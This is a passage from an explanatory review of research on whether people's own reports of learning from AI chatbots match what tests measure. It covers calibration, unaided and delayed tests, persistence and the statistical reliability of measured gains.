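The three-day delay before the test could also matter. Pupils rated each method within minutes of using it, and the chatbot may have given them a better understanding at first that then faded faster. If so, their ratings were accurate about their understanding at the time but did not predict what they would remember. A test on the same day would have shown whether they understood more at first with the chatbot.

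In the Chilean and web search experiments, people's writing may have reflected their effort as well as their knowledge. El Día notes that the Chilean students who read the explanations as plain text stayed closer to the original wording, so they may have earned some of their marks by remembering phrases. Melumad and Yun found that chatbot users put less effort into their advice, and PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of that advice. Some people may have written generic advice because they had learned only generalities, and others because they wanted to finish. When chatbot users then said they had learned less, they may have been judging their knowledge by the thin advice they had just written.

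The GPT Base result is harder to attribute to the test, because those pupils had practised solving mathematics problems and the exam contained similar ones. They might have learned something else from the chatbot, such as how to get a solution out of it, but a mathematics teacher who asked whether they had learned as much as their classmates would not mean that.

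## When do users' reports come close to the measured change?

The best evidence for asking users comes from the second session of the experiment by Contractor and Reyes. A week after studying their topic, the students took a ten-question test without AI. They then estimated how many questions they had got right and how many they would have got right in the other group. The difference between the two estimates is the gain each student attributed to AI.

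Access to AI raised scores by 5.1 percentage points, or about half a question. Students with access estimated the gain at 3.8 points on average, close to the measured gain, while students without access estimated it at 25.2.

The table shows both parts of each estimate as percentages of questions answered correctly. The measured score with AI is the average score of the group without access to AI plus the estimated effect.

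| | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 54.6 | 49.5 | 5.1 |
| Guesses by students with access | 37.2 | 33.4 | 3.8 |
| Guesses by students without access | 62.7 | 37.5 | 25.2 |

The students with access to AI underestimated their own score by about 17 points and the score they would have got without AI by about 16 points, so the errors nearly cancelled out in the difference between the two scores. The students without access underestimated their own score by 12 points and overestimated the score they would have got with AI by 8 points, so they overestimated the difference by 20 points.

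One group did much better, and the difference probably comes from having had AI in this particular study session, since Contractor and Reyes assigned access at random. The question format can't explain the difference, because both groups answered the same questions after the same kind of test. General familiarity with AI can't explain it either, because more than 80 percent of students at the college already used AI.

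Students may think of AI as something that helps while they work. A student who hadn't studied with ChatGPT could easily imagine having it open during the test, and so estimate how well she would do with its help instead of how much she would have remembered. Students who had studied with it and then taken a test without it were less likely to make that mistake.

### Why the match is weaker evidence than it looks

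Small effects are easier to guess correctly. If every student with access had said that AI made no difference, their average guess would have been off by only 5.1 points, compared with 1.3 for their actual guesses. Of these students, 45 percent did say it made no difference, while 38 percent thought AI had raised their score and 17 percent thought it had lowered it. A student who doesn't know how AI affected her score may well answer "no difference", which is nearly right here but would be far off if AI had raised scores by 20 points.

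Both averages are also uncertain. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about half a point to nearly 10 points. The students' average guess is uncertain by at least 3 points in either direction, because there were only about a hundred students and their answers varied widely.

The students' guesses were on average about 15 points away from the measured effect, three times as far as if everyone had answered "no difference". Those who did answer "no difference" were only 5.1 points away, so the rest must have been more than 23 points away on average, or over two questions out of ten. The students weren't necessarily wrong about themselves, because AI may have raised one student's score by 20 points and lowered another's by 10. Nobody can check this, since the score a particular student would have got in the other group can't be observed.

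Records of who used the AI provide a partial check on the individual answers. About a third of the students with access never used the ChatGPT account they were given. Hardly any of these students used another AI tool, so AI can't have taught them much. If the reports were accurate, the students who credited AI with a gain should mostly be ones who used the account. But Contractor and Reyes found that students who reported an above-median gain were no more likely to have used it than the others. The estimated difference was 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 22 points, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Some students may also have answered a different question, such as how much AI would have helped if they had used it. Even so, the result gives little support to the idea that individual students could tell how much AI had helped them.

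The same students were less accurate about how much AI had helped others. Those with access thought it had raised other students' scores by 10.6 points, about twice the measured effect. Perhaps using AI in the session corrected only their beliefs about themselves. They may also have been reluctant to admit how much AI had helped them, just as students seem to underreport using it. If so, their estimate of their own gain, 3.8 points, may be close to the measured effect partly because embarrassment lowered it.

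Contractor and Reyes also report that the kinds of students who benefited most from AI perceived the largest gains. They compared two dozen subgroups, defined by traits such as sex, grades, field of study and experience with AI. This pattern could be better evidence than the overall average, because students who always answer "no difference" wouldn't produce it.

The measured differences between subgroups may be mostly noise. Some subgroups had as few as about 40 students, and one student could belong to many of them. When the researchers tested eight characteristics separately, none clearly changed how much AI helped on the second test. The perceived gains in the comparison also range from roughly 5 to 25 points, while students with access perceived an average gain of only 3.8, so the comparison seems to include students without access, who were guessing about something they hadn't tried.

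Using AI doesn't always correct people's expectations of it. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which experienced software developers expected AI to make them 24 percent faster. Afterwards, they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had slowed them down by 19 percent. The developers were judging their speed, though, not how much they had learned.

Students seem to understand in general how AI can affect learning. When asked to explain this in their own words, 54 percent of those who gave a usable answer said the effect depends on how people use AI. Among those who named at least one specific way AI affects learning, 69 percent named both a benefit and a harm. But students could know all this from a newspaper article and still not know whether they had learned anything from their own half hour with ChatGPT.

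A researcher could reasonably use this kind of question to estimate the average gain of a group that has just used a chatbot. The experiment gives much less reason to trust one student's answer.

### When users have to explain things back

A chatbot could also make users' reports more accurate by showing them what they haven't understood. In the small experiment by Eleftheriou and colleagues, the self-explanation version asked users to explain what they had understood and corrected their explanations. Two other versions raised counterarguments or gave hints instead of answers.

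The table shows ratings out of 5 and marks out of 3 as percentages, to check the claim that explaining things back left users the best calibrated. A rating of 1 counts as 0 percent.

| Version | Average rating | Average mark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 4.65 (91%) | 1.90 (63%) | 28 points |
| Explaining back | 4.32 (83%) | 2.36 (79%) | 4 points |

The gap between ratings and marks is 24 points smaller for people who explained things back. About 15 of those points come from their higher marks and only 8 from their lower ratings. Both groups rated themselves near the top of the scale. If people tend to choose 4 or 5 however much they have learned, any chatbot that raises their marks will also make them seem better at judging their own understanding. Eleftheriou and colleagues describe the people who explained things back as underconfident, but with this conversion their ratings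 were still slightly higher than their marks.

The sample is too small to support the claim. The marks on this task did not clearly differ between the four versions overall (p = 0.156), and the difference between explaining back and the plain chatbot was uncertain after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.073). Eleftheriou and colleagues report no test of whether the gap between ratings and marks changed. Most of the statistics they list for perceived understanding are identical to those for the marks, so they may not have tested the ratings separately.

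In the clearest result, people who received hints did much better than users of the plain chatbot on a logic puzzle about weighing coins (p = 0.002). This is evidence that hints help people solve problems, but it doesn't show that hints help people judge what they know.

Explaining a chatbot's answer back may still help people judge how well they understood it. One participant described scrolling up to the answer after explaining it, "to be sure if I understood it right". Someone who only reads the answer doesn't have that reason to check.

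*Beyond Access* (2026), a study of undergraduates learning statistics, offers some support for guided chatbot use. Students who used a chatbot with guidance assessed themselves more accurately than those who used it without restrictions or not at all. Their self-assessments also correlated most strongly with how they did without help. These correlations are more useful than matching averages because they show that students who rated themselves higher tended to know more. An ordinary chatbot doesn't always leave people overconfident, since the students with unrestricted access tended to underrate themselves. The clearest overconfidence was among students who had no chatbot.

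Making users do more of the thinking doesn't always lower their ratings of how much they learned. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), participants whose AI tutor led them towards answers with questions (Socratic questioning) rated their learning 0.52 standard deviations higher than participants who only received explanations. Researchers therefore can't adjust ratings upwards on the assumption that a more demanding chatbot makes users underrate their learning.

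Explaining things to a chatbot can also teach people something that an ordinary test doesn't measure. In *Practice Less, Explain More* (2026), calculus students practised for an hour, and some of them explained their reasoning to a chatbot in their own words. Afterwards, these students solved ordinary problems no better than the others, but they gave better explanations of how to solve unfamiliar ones. They would probably have been right to say that they could explain the material better, but probably wrong to say that they would get more exam answers right. Asking them "How much did you learn?" wouldn't distinguish between these claims.

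### Feedback on how people use the chatbot

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tried to help people notice how much of their work they were handing over to AI. They had 704 adults in the UK practise ten fraction problems. Most participants could ask a chatbot for help, but it gave the complete answer only if they explicitly asked for it.

After each problem, some participants read a short AI-generated note about how they had used the chatbot, what this meant for their practice, and what to watch for in the next problems. The researchers call this metacognitive feedback because it is meant to help people monitor their own thinking. After the practice, everyone predicted how many of six new problems they would solve, then tried to solve them without AI.

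The feedback roughly halved the odds that someone asked for the complete answer to a problem. It also raised the odds of solving each test problem by about half, although the evidence for this was weaker (95% confidence interval from 2 percent lower to 133 percent higher). But Maier and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how close people's predictions were to their scores, and the feedback didn't clearly help people tell which of their answers were correct. So people seem to have learned more without becoming better at judging what they knew.

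The feedback may have been the wrong kind, because it told people how much work they had left to the chatbot but not how accurate their predictions were. Feedback on accuracy seemed to help in the courses that Sitzmann and colleagues reviewed. All participants in the fractions experiment also saw the correct solution after each practice problem, which may already have given them a good idea of how they were doing. Researchers could test the older finding with a chatbot by asking people to predict whether they will solve each practice problem and then showing them how often their predictions were right.

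The fractions experiment also shows that people can be good judges of a specific, familiar skill. Participants rated how confident they were that they could do the task without AI. Among those who had the chatbot, each extra point of confidence was associated with 2.4 times the odds of solving a test problem, for example a 78 percent chance instead of 60 percent. But most adults know from school whether they are good at fractions, so this rating is weak evidence of what they learned in the session.

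### Conditions for trusting a report

Some conditions make a reported gain more believable, but the evidence for them is uneven. Researchers have rarely varied one condition at a time in chatbot experiments.

| Condition | Evidence from AI use | Older evidence or theory |
|---|---|---|
| The person has used the chatbot for this task | Randomised access made guesses about the gain more accurate (Contractor and Reyes), but the software developers were still wrong | Trump supporters were poor at predicting how a conviction would affect them |
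| The question asks for one score with the chatbot and one without | Worked for the average among students with access; no comparison with other question formats | In political surveys, gave the right direction more often than change questions did, but often the wrong size |
| The person has just tried the task without help | Ratings agreed with results in the Python and web search experiments; neither compared ratings before and after the task | Explaining something lowers inflated ratings, but taking a test first hardly improves the correlation with scores |
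| The question names a specific, familiar skill | Confidence with fractions predicted test results (Maier and colleagues) | Meta-analyses found higher correlations for specific abilities |
| The chatbot guided the person or asked for explanations | Better self-assessment with guidance (*Beyond Access*); weak evidence for explaining back (Eleftheriou and colleagues) | Trying to explain something exposes gaps |
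| The person has found out how accurate earlier self-ratings were | Not tested; feedback on AI use alone did not clearly help | Supported by research on training courses |
| Nobody with a stake in the result can see who gave which answer | Not tested | Supported by surveys on sensitive topics |
| The methods under comparison are equally easy and enjoyable | English pupils rated the chatbot more helpful than notes, which were harder work and taught them more | Harvard students felt they learned more from smooth lectures; in theory, equal bias cancels out |

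A report can meet several of these conditions and still be far from the truth. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the students without AI access had just taken an unaided test and answered a counterfactual question about a specific score, but they overestimated the effect of AI by 20 points.

Which conditions matter most depends on what the researcher wants to know. Suppose a university wants to know how much its new chatbot helps statistics students on average. It could give them a short quiz without the chatbot, then ask how many questions they got right and how many they would have got right if they had studied without it. These answers would be a poor guide to which students learned least, because individual guesses vary so much. To find those students, the university should ask about specific skills, such as calculating a confidence interval, and let students practise judging themselves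 first. Even then, the answers may mostly identify the students who know least, some of whom may have learned a lot.

If the university wants to use students' reports to judge whether the chatbot teaches more than a textbook, the most important condition is that students find both equally easy and enjoyable. Better survey questions can't ensure this. A researcher could ask students how easy and enjoyable they found each method, but would still need test scores from both groups to find out how much ease and enjoyment affected their reports of learning.

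## What can be measured instead of asking?

The score a person gets while using the chatbot is the easiest to collect but also the most misleading, because the chatbot may have done most of the task.

### Scores that people get with help

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the entrance test for American law schools. Participants had ChatGPT open beside the problems and had to send it at least one message about each. They solved 13.0 problems on average but guessed afterwards that they had solved 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7 over 100 attempts. In an earlier study, 3,543 people who tried the same problems without AI averaged 9.5.

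A participant could have matched the group's average by pasting every problem into ChatGPT and copying the answers, so a score of 13 is little evidence of anyone's own reasoning. Participants' guesses about their own scores may also have partly reflected how good they thought ChatGPT was. They thought it would have solved 17.7 problems by itself, about four too many, and 59 percent described relying on it heavily. Someone who copies answers from a system they think is that good will expect a high score.

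Participants estimated the benefit of using ChatGPT more accurately. They guessed they would have solved 11.6 problems without it, which implies a gain of 4.9, compared with a measured difference of about 3.5. Here too, they overestimated their scores both with and without ChatGPT, so the errors partly cancelled out. The measured difference is rough, though, because it compares people from two separate studies.

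*Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes a second experiment by the same researchers, with 452 people. One group worked without AI. Everyone could earn a bonus by guessing their own score correctly, but the ChatGPT users still guessed too high. They were probably not boasting, since an inflated guess would have lost them the bonus.

Neither experiment gave the ChatGPT users an unaided test afterwards, so the scores don't show whether anyone got better at logic.

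Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, collected both kinds of score at the University of New South Wales. They gave computer science students 30 minutes to write three short C programs. Some could use ChatGPT and others web search without AI. The students answered ten open questions about the tasks immediately afterwards and again 48 hours later, both times without seeing their code. The table gives the average scores of the 55 students in the analysis.

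| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Programs, written with help | 89% | 69% |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |

The ChatGPT users scored 20 points higher on the programs and 12 or 13 points lower on recall. None of these differences is likely to be due to chance.

However, the questions tested memory of this piece of work as well as knowledge of programming. For one question, students had to write down a line of code from their own program. Immediately after the session, 85 percent of the web search group could do this accurately, compared with 48 percent of the ChatGPT group. A student who had pasted in ChatGPT's code could fail that question and still know as much C as before. The ChatGPT users also spent less time on the tasks, about 16 minutes instead of 24, which may be one reason they remembered less.

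Working programmers can also learn less when AI helps them finish a task. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 regular users of the programming language Python to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone in the assistant group finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 others ran out of time. On a 27-point quiz taken without AI, the assistant group scored 4.15 points lower. That is 15 percent of the total, although Shen and Tamkin report 17 percent.

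The programmers without AI also rated their learning higher, so in this case a survey would have ranked the two groups in the same order as the quiz. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them without help, which may have taught them this skill.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant. Seven people who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent on the quiz, while four who had it write all their code averaged 39 percent. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who were more curious about Trio may have both asked more questions and learned more.

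People can misjudge their speed with AI as well as their scores. In an experiment by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, software developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. According to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks, with AI use randomly allowed or forbidden for each task.

That slowdown is now out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, developers from the original study took 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, though chance could explain both results. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because 30 to 50 percent of developers held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Asking developers how much faster they are doesn't solve the problem, because METR considers their estimates "quite unreliable". Studies of learning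 could have a similar problem if students refuse to join a group that has to work without a chatbot.

### Testing people without the chatbot, now and later

In an unaided test, every group answers the same questions without the chatbot after the learning session. The researcher writes the questions and the marking key before the study starts. Also testing people before the session shows how much each person improved and makes the comparison between groups more precise.

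In online studies, it is hard to make sure that people work without AI when they are supposed to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the people who were told not to use AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, which had stricter warnings, about 25 percent still did. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could record people's screens.

A delayed test measures what people retained. The researcher tests them again a few days or weeks later, preferably without warning so that they don't revise. In the New South Wales experiment, the gap between the groups was almost the same after 48 hours as on the first day, so the ChatGPT users had learned less to begin with but did not clearly forget faster. The students answered the same ten questions both times, and the first attempt may have helped them remember. Giving some students only the later test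 would show how much it helped.

People who learn with AI don't always do worse on tests taken without it. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) compared beginners who had learned Python with or without Codex, an early AI code generator. On a test the next day, the Codex group averaged 61.3 percent for writing programs and the other group 62.9 percent. For modifying existing programs, the averages were 59.7 and 59.3 percent. Bergh and Vassar report that the groups did not differ significantly a week later either.

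The analysis left out topics that a learner had completed less than half of. If beginners without Codex got stuck more often, this would have removed more of their weakest results and made Codex look less helpful than it was.

### New problems and written explanations

A person can pass a test by remembering the answers to questions she has already seen. To find out whether she can apply what she learned, a researcher gives her a problem that the conversation didn't cover but that depends on the same principle. After a conversation about CRISPR, for example, the test could ask what would happen if a few letters of the guide RNA were wrong. Including some familiar questions also helps, because someone who fails only the new ones probably remembers the material but can't apply it.

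The new problems shouldn't be too different from what people learned. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) note that training on a cognitive task generally improves performance on that task, but that the improvement is highly specific to it. So users could learn a lot about CRISPR and still do no better on general questions about scientific reasoning. The fractions test by Maier and colleagues stayed close to what people had practised, since it used new problems of the same type. Shen and Tamkin's quiz was less similar to the practice, since people had to find errors in code after tasks in which they had written it.

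Written explanations can show whether a person can put the steps of a mechanism together without multiple-choice options. The researcher first decides what earns marks. An explanation of CRISPR gene editing, for example, might earn one mark for saying that the guide RNA leads Cas9 to the matching DNA, one for saying that Cas9 cuts the DNA, and one for saying how the cell's repair changes the gene. Graders then mark the explanations without knowing who used the chatbot, so their opinion of AI can't affect the marks.

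At least two people should grade each explanation, to check that the marks don't depend on who gives them. In the New South Wales experiment, three people gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points, and the researchers averaged their totals. The graders' agreement was .94, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The marks are therefore reliable, but they may not be a valid measure of what people learned.

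### Giving up

A chatbot might leave people's knowledge unchanged but make them less willing to work on a problem without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three online experiments that recruited 1,222 people. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions, and a randomly chosen group had an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had the answers. Then the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems. They could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

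The table shows what people did with the last three problems.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in their first version. They excluded people who had solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but the AI users could pass this check by copying answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more people who were bad at fractions stayed in the AI group. In the second version, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took first without AI. The gap in solved problems fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could easily have been due to chance.

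The reading experiment gives better evidence that people became more likely to give up, because its difference in skipping was too large to attribute to chance. That difference could still have causes other than lost persistence. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as independent of ability, but people have more reason to skip a problem they can't solve. Some may also have been annoyed at losing the assistant. In the last two experiments, the other group lost a sidebar of worked examples or test tips at the same point, but they probably missed it less than the AI group missed GPT-5.

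Counting skips also helps researchers interpret test scores, because a skipped problem and a wrong answer both score zero. If the participants in the reading experiment could have solved every problem they skipped, the AI group would have solved 84 percent and the other group 90 percent, a gap of 6 points instead of 13. Skipping could therefore explain at most about half the gap, and the AI users also gave more wrong answers.

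All three experiments tested people within minutes of taking the AI away, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day. A researcher could find out by giving both groups a hard problem a week later and recording how long they work on it before they stop.

### Saying "I don't know"

People can show that they know the limits of their knowledge by declining to answer a question. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let participants decline to answer questions chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong. ProPakistani's *AI is Making People 3x More Stupid But 2x More Confident* reports that the researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 participants.

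*AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) found that people without AI said "I don't know" 44 percent of the time and were right 27 percent of the time. With AI, they said "I don't know" 3 percent of the time and were right 9 percent of the time, while their average confidence rose from 30 to 76 percent. If these are percentages of all the questions, wrong answers rose from 29 to 88 percent. Paying people for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped a little, raising "I don't know" responses to 8 percent and right answers to 16 percent.

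Real chatbots are right much more often than the one in this experiment. It makes sense for someone whose chatbot is usually right to answer more questions when she has its advice, even though doing so would have hurt her in this experiment. The participants also had the advice in front of them when they answered, so the results don't show whether AI makes people less willing to admit ignorance later.

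A researcher could add an "I don't know" option to an unaided test and count right, wrong and "I don't know" answers separately. For example, a user might first get three questions right and one wrong, and answer "I don't know" to six. After talking with a chatbot, she might get five right and four wrong, and answer "I don't know" to one. An ordinary test score would show her two-point gain but not the increase from one wrong answer to four.

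### Catching the chatbot's mistakes

Users may also learn when to check what a chatbot tells them. A researcher can test this by giving people chatbot answers with a few planted errors, then recording whether they open the sources and whether they correct the errors. Corrections are better evidence of checking, since people can open a source without reading it.

Counting only corrected errors would reward people who distrust everything. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) avoids this by separately scoring how often people agree with the AI when it is right and how often they reach the right answer when it is wrong. In one of its experiments, participants answered ten logic questions with an AI's suggestions. If the AI were right on eight of ten questions, a person who accepted every suggestion would get eight right but repeat both errors. A person who corrected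 both errors but rejected four good suggestions would get only six right.

To find out whether an earlier conversation changed how well people check answers, the researcher has to give the same set to people who had that conversation and people who didn't.

### Scoring confidence

Researchers can score calibration if people state how likely they think each of their answers is to be right. If someone answers ten questions, says she is 85 percent sure of each answer, and gets six right, her accuracy is 60 percent and she is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

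The Brier score measures how far each stated confidence was from the result. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, squares the difference between that number and the confidence, and averages the squares. Lower is better. For her ten answers, the score is

$$\frac{6 \times (0.85 - 1)^2 + 4 \times (0.85 - 0)^2}{10} = \frac{0.135 + 2.89}{10} = 0.3025$$

Nearly all of this comes from the four wrong answers. If she had said 60 percent each time, she would have scored 0.24. Saying 50 percent every time always gives 0.25, so with her actual confidence she did worse than someone who said they had no idea whether any answer was right.

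Paying people by their Brier score gives them a reason to state their confidence honestly. Let $p$ be the chance a person really gives herself of being right, and $q$ the chance she states. The squared error she expects is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

She can't change the first term on the right by stating a different number. The second term is zero if she states the number she believes, and it grows as her stated number moves above or below that.

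Suppose a researcher pays a student one dollar per answer, minus the squared error of her stated confidence in dollars. If she privately thinks she has a 60 percent chance of being right, she can expect to earn 76 cents by saying 60 percent, about 70 cents by saying 85 percent, and 60 cents by saying 100 percent.

The researcher has to square the error before subtracting it. Otherwise, the same student could expect 52 cents for saying 60 percent and 60 cents for saying 100 percent, so she would do best by exaggerating. Even with squaring, a student who hates to lose money may say something closer to 50 percent to limit her loss if she is wrong. And the payment can't correct sincere mistakes, such as those that probably cost the ChatGPT users their bonus.

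The Brier score also depends on how much people know. Someone who gets nine answers out of ten right and says 90 percent each time scores 0.09, while someone who gets six right and says 60 percent scores 0.24, although both are perfectly calibrated. Researchers should therefore report overconfidence separately. The user imagined at the start went from four right answers at 40 percent confidence to six at 90 percent. Her Brier score would worsen from 0.24 to 0.33, because her overconfidence outweighs what she learned.

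Even perfectly calibrated people may not know which of their answers are wrong. Someone who reports 60 percent confidence in every answer and gets six out of ten right can't tell from those ratings which four are wrong. To measure how well a person's confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones, researchers pair each right answer with each wrong one and calculate the share of pairs in which she was more confident in the right answer, counting ties as half. The result is called the area under the curve, or AUC. It is 0.5 if her confidence is no guide to which answers are right, and 1 if she was more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one.

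In the logic experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people were bad at telling which of their answers were wrong. They were 82 percent confident on average when they were right and 77 percent when they were wrong, and the AUC for how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones was typically around 0.6. They were also overconfident, averaging about 81 percent confidence but only about 65 percent correct.

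People's confidence in an AI's answers can change separately from their ability to tell the right ones from the wrong ones. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes experiments with 301 people in which longer explanations from an AI increased confidence but did not improve this ability.

Having people rate their confidence in each answer separately also matters. In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate* (Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues, 2026), 503 people judged whether news headlines were accurate. People who were confident in a specific judgement were more likely to be right, while those confident in their abilities in general were more likely to be wrong.

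### Matching measures to effects

The table below lists measures that can detect each effect of a conversation, with examples about CRISPR. It leaves out assisted performance. Every measure needs a comparison, either with the same person before the conversation or with people who didn't have it.

| Effect of the conversation | Measures that can detect it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls a fact | Unaided test | Name the enzyme that usually cuts the DNA |
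| Still knows it later | Delayed unaided test | The same question a week later, without warning |
| Can explain a mechanism | Explanation graded blind | Describe each step from the guide RNA to the changed gene |
| Can apply what she learned | Test with new problems | Predict what happens if part of the guide RNA is wrong |
| Has dropped a false belief | Unaided test before and after, with confidence ratings | Does editing a patient's blood cells change what her children inherit? |
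| Judges her own knowledge better | Overconfidence, Brier score and AUC; "I don't know" on an unaided test | Declines to answer a question about an enzyme that doesn't exist |
| Knows when to trust a chatbot | Planted errors, scored together with correct answers she rejects | Corrects a wrong claim about DNA repair and keeps the true ones |
| Keeps trying without help | Problems skipped, time spent before stopping | Works on a hard question about gene editing with no chatbot open |
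| Has changed her opinion | Later choices, such as petitions, donations or votes | Gives part of her payment to a charity for gene therapy |

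## How far can the behavioural measures themselves be trusted?

Suppose a researcher tests 200 people before and after a conversation with a chatbot, subtracts each person's first score from the second, and finds that these gains barely correlate with how much people say they learned. This could happen because people can't judge their own learning, or because the measured gains are mostly noise, even if people judge their learning fairly well.

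### Why gains are noisier than scores

A measured gain contains the errors of two tests. Subtracting one score from the other also removes something both tests measured well, which is how much more some people knew than others all along. If the scores on both tests vary equally, the reliability of the gain is

$$r_{gain} = \frac{r_1 + r_2 - 2r_{12}}{2 - 2r_{12}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reliabilities of the tests and $r_{12}$ is the correlation between their scores. Two tests with a reliability of .8 are respectable. If they correlate at .6, the gain has a reliability of only (0.8 + 0.8 − 1.2) / (2 − 1.2) = .5.

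If the standard deviation on each test is 15 points, each score has a typical error of 6.7 points and each gain a typical error of 9.5. People's true gains also have a standard deviation of 9.5 points, so half the variance in measured gains is noise. Someone who really gained 10 points has about a one in three chance of a measured gain below 0.5 or above 19.5.

The reliability is even lower when everyone learns about the same amount. If the two tests correlate at .75 instead of .6, the reliability falls to .2. If they correlate at .8, it is zero, because everyone's true gain is then identical. The tests could still show an average gain of 10 points.

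Short quizzes add more noise. A student with a 60 percent chance of answering each of five questions correctly gets exactly three right only about 35 percent of the time. If two such quizzes each have a reliability of .4 and correlate at .3, the gain in score from one to the other has a reliability of about .14.

When groups are randomly assigned, this noise averages out if enough people take part. But adding people doesn't make up for a poor choice of questions. If everyone answers the same five questions, and three cover something the chatbot explains especially well, the chatbot group will have an advantage. Drawing each person's questions at random from a larger set would help.

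### How noise weakens a correlation

The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how much unreliable measures weaken a correlation:

$$r_{observed} = r_{true} \times \sqrt{r_{report} \times r_{gain}}$$

Suppose the true correlation between reported and real gains is .6, and reliability is .7 for the reports and .5 for the measured gains. The researcher will see a correlation of about .6 × √.35 = .35. With gains from the five-question quizzes, it would be about .19. A weak correlation is therefore poor evidence against self-reports unless the researcher knows how reliable the test is.

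Measurement noise can't explain every weak correlation. If two measures have reliabilities of .7 and .5, an observed correlation of .05 implies a true one of only about .08. At least one measure would have to be almost pure noise for a true correlation of .6 to produce the near-zero correlations Bowman found between reported and measured growth at college.

Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) did this in *The reliability paradox* for two tasks in which people have to stop themselves from pressing a key, and the correlation rose from .52 to .90. They warn that the corrected figure is only an estimate, because it depends on estimates of both tasks' reliability.

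The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. In the experiments with Python lessons, students rated their learning just after a test that had confirmed each correct answer. A lucky guess could have raised both the score and the rating, which would make the two agree more closely than they should.

### Why self-reports and tasks disagree in psychology

Psychologists often measure a trait with both a questionnaire and a task. Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, report that average correlations between the two ranged from 0 to .20 for self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity. They attribute the weak correlations partly to unreliable tasks.

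Hedge and colleagues had students do seven such tasks twice, three weeks apart. In one, students pressed a key to show which way an arrow was pointing, while the arrows around it pointed the same or the opposite way. The researchers subtracted each student's reaction time with matching arrows from the time with conflicting ones. In their first study, the two reaction times had reliabilities of .74 and .66, but the difference between them had a reliability of only .40.

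Another task used large letters made up of small ones. People responded faster to the large letter, and this effect was about the same size in both sessions. Yet its reliability was zero, so a student's result in the first session did not predict their result in the second. Because the effect varies little from person to person, tasks like this detect it easily but rank people poorly.

The same students also filled in a questionnaire about how impulsive they were, and its scales had reliabilities of .70 to .91. This doesn't make the questionnaire more accurate, since people can be consistently wrong about themselves.

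Some of the unreliability may come from how researchers analyse the tasks. In *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks*, a similar set of tasks appeared to have poor reliability under traditional statistics, but almost all of them had good to excellent reliability under a statistical model that separates differences between people from variation between trials. Such models need many responses from each person. The arrow task had 720 trials, while a chatbot study may have five quiz questions.

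Knowledge tests should rank people better than these tasks do, because test writers can choose questions that only some people get right. The problem applies more directly to measured gains, which are also differences between two scores. If half an hour with a chatbot teaches nearly everyone the same three facts, a test will show clearly that the chatbot works but will be of little use for identifying who learned most.

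Dang and colleagues attribute the weak correlations between tasks and self-reports only partly to unreliable tasks. Some reliable tasks also correlate weakly with self-reports, and correcting for unreliability doesn't always strengthen the correlation. They argue that the two methods measure different things. A task usually shows the best a person can do in an unusual, tightly controlled situation, while people answer questionnaires about how they typically behave in everyday life. For example, people with narcissistic or psychopathic traits do about as well as others on reliable tests of empathy but report much less empathy. They may be able to recognise other people's feelings but lack the motivation to do so.

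This explanation hardly applies to someone guessing her score on a test she has just taken, because the guess and the score are about the same thing. It applies much more to habits. A user may rarely check what a chatbot tells her but find every planted error when a researcher asks her to look for them. If she says she rarely checks, her report and the test result are both correct. The question "How much did you learn?" falls in between, since the user may be thinking of things the test left out.

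### When a test favours one group

A reliable test can still lead to the wrong conclusion about which method taught more. This can happen through a ceiling effect, where the questions are too easy to distinguish between people who know a lot.

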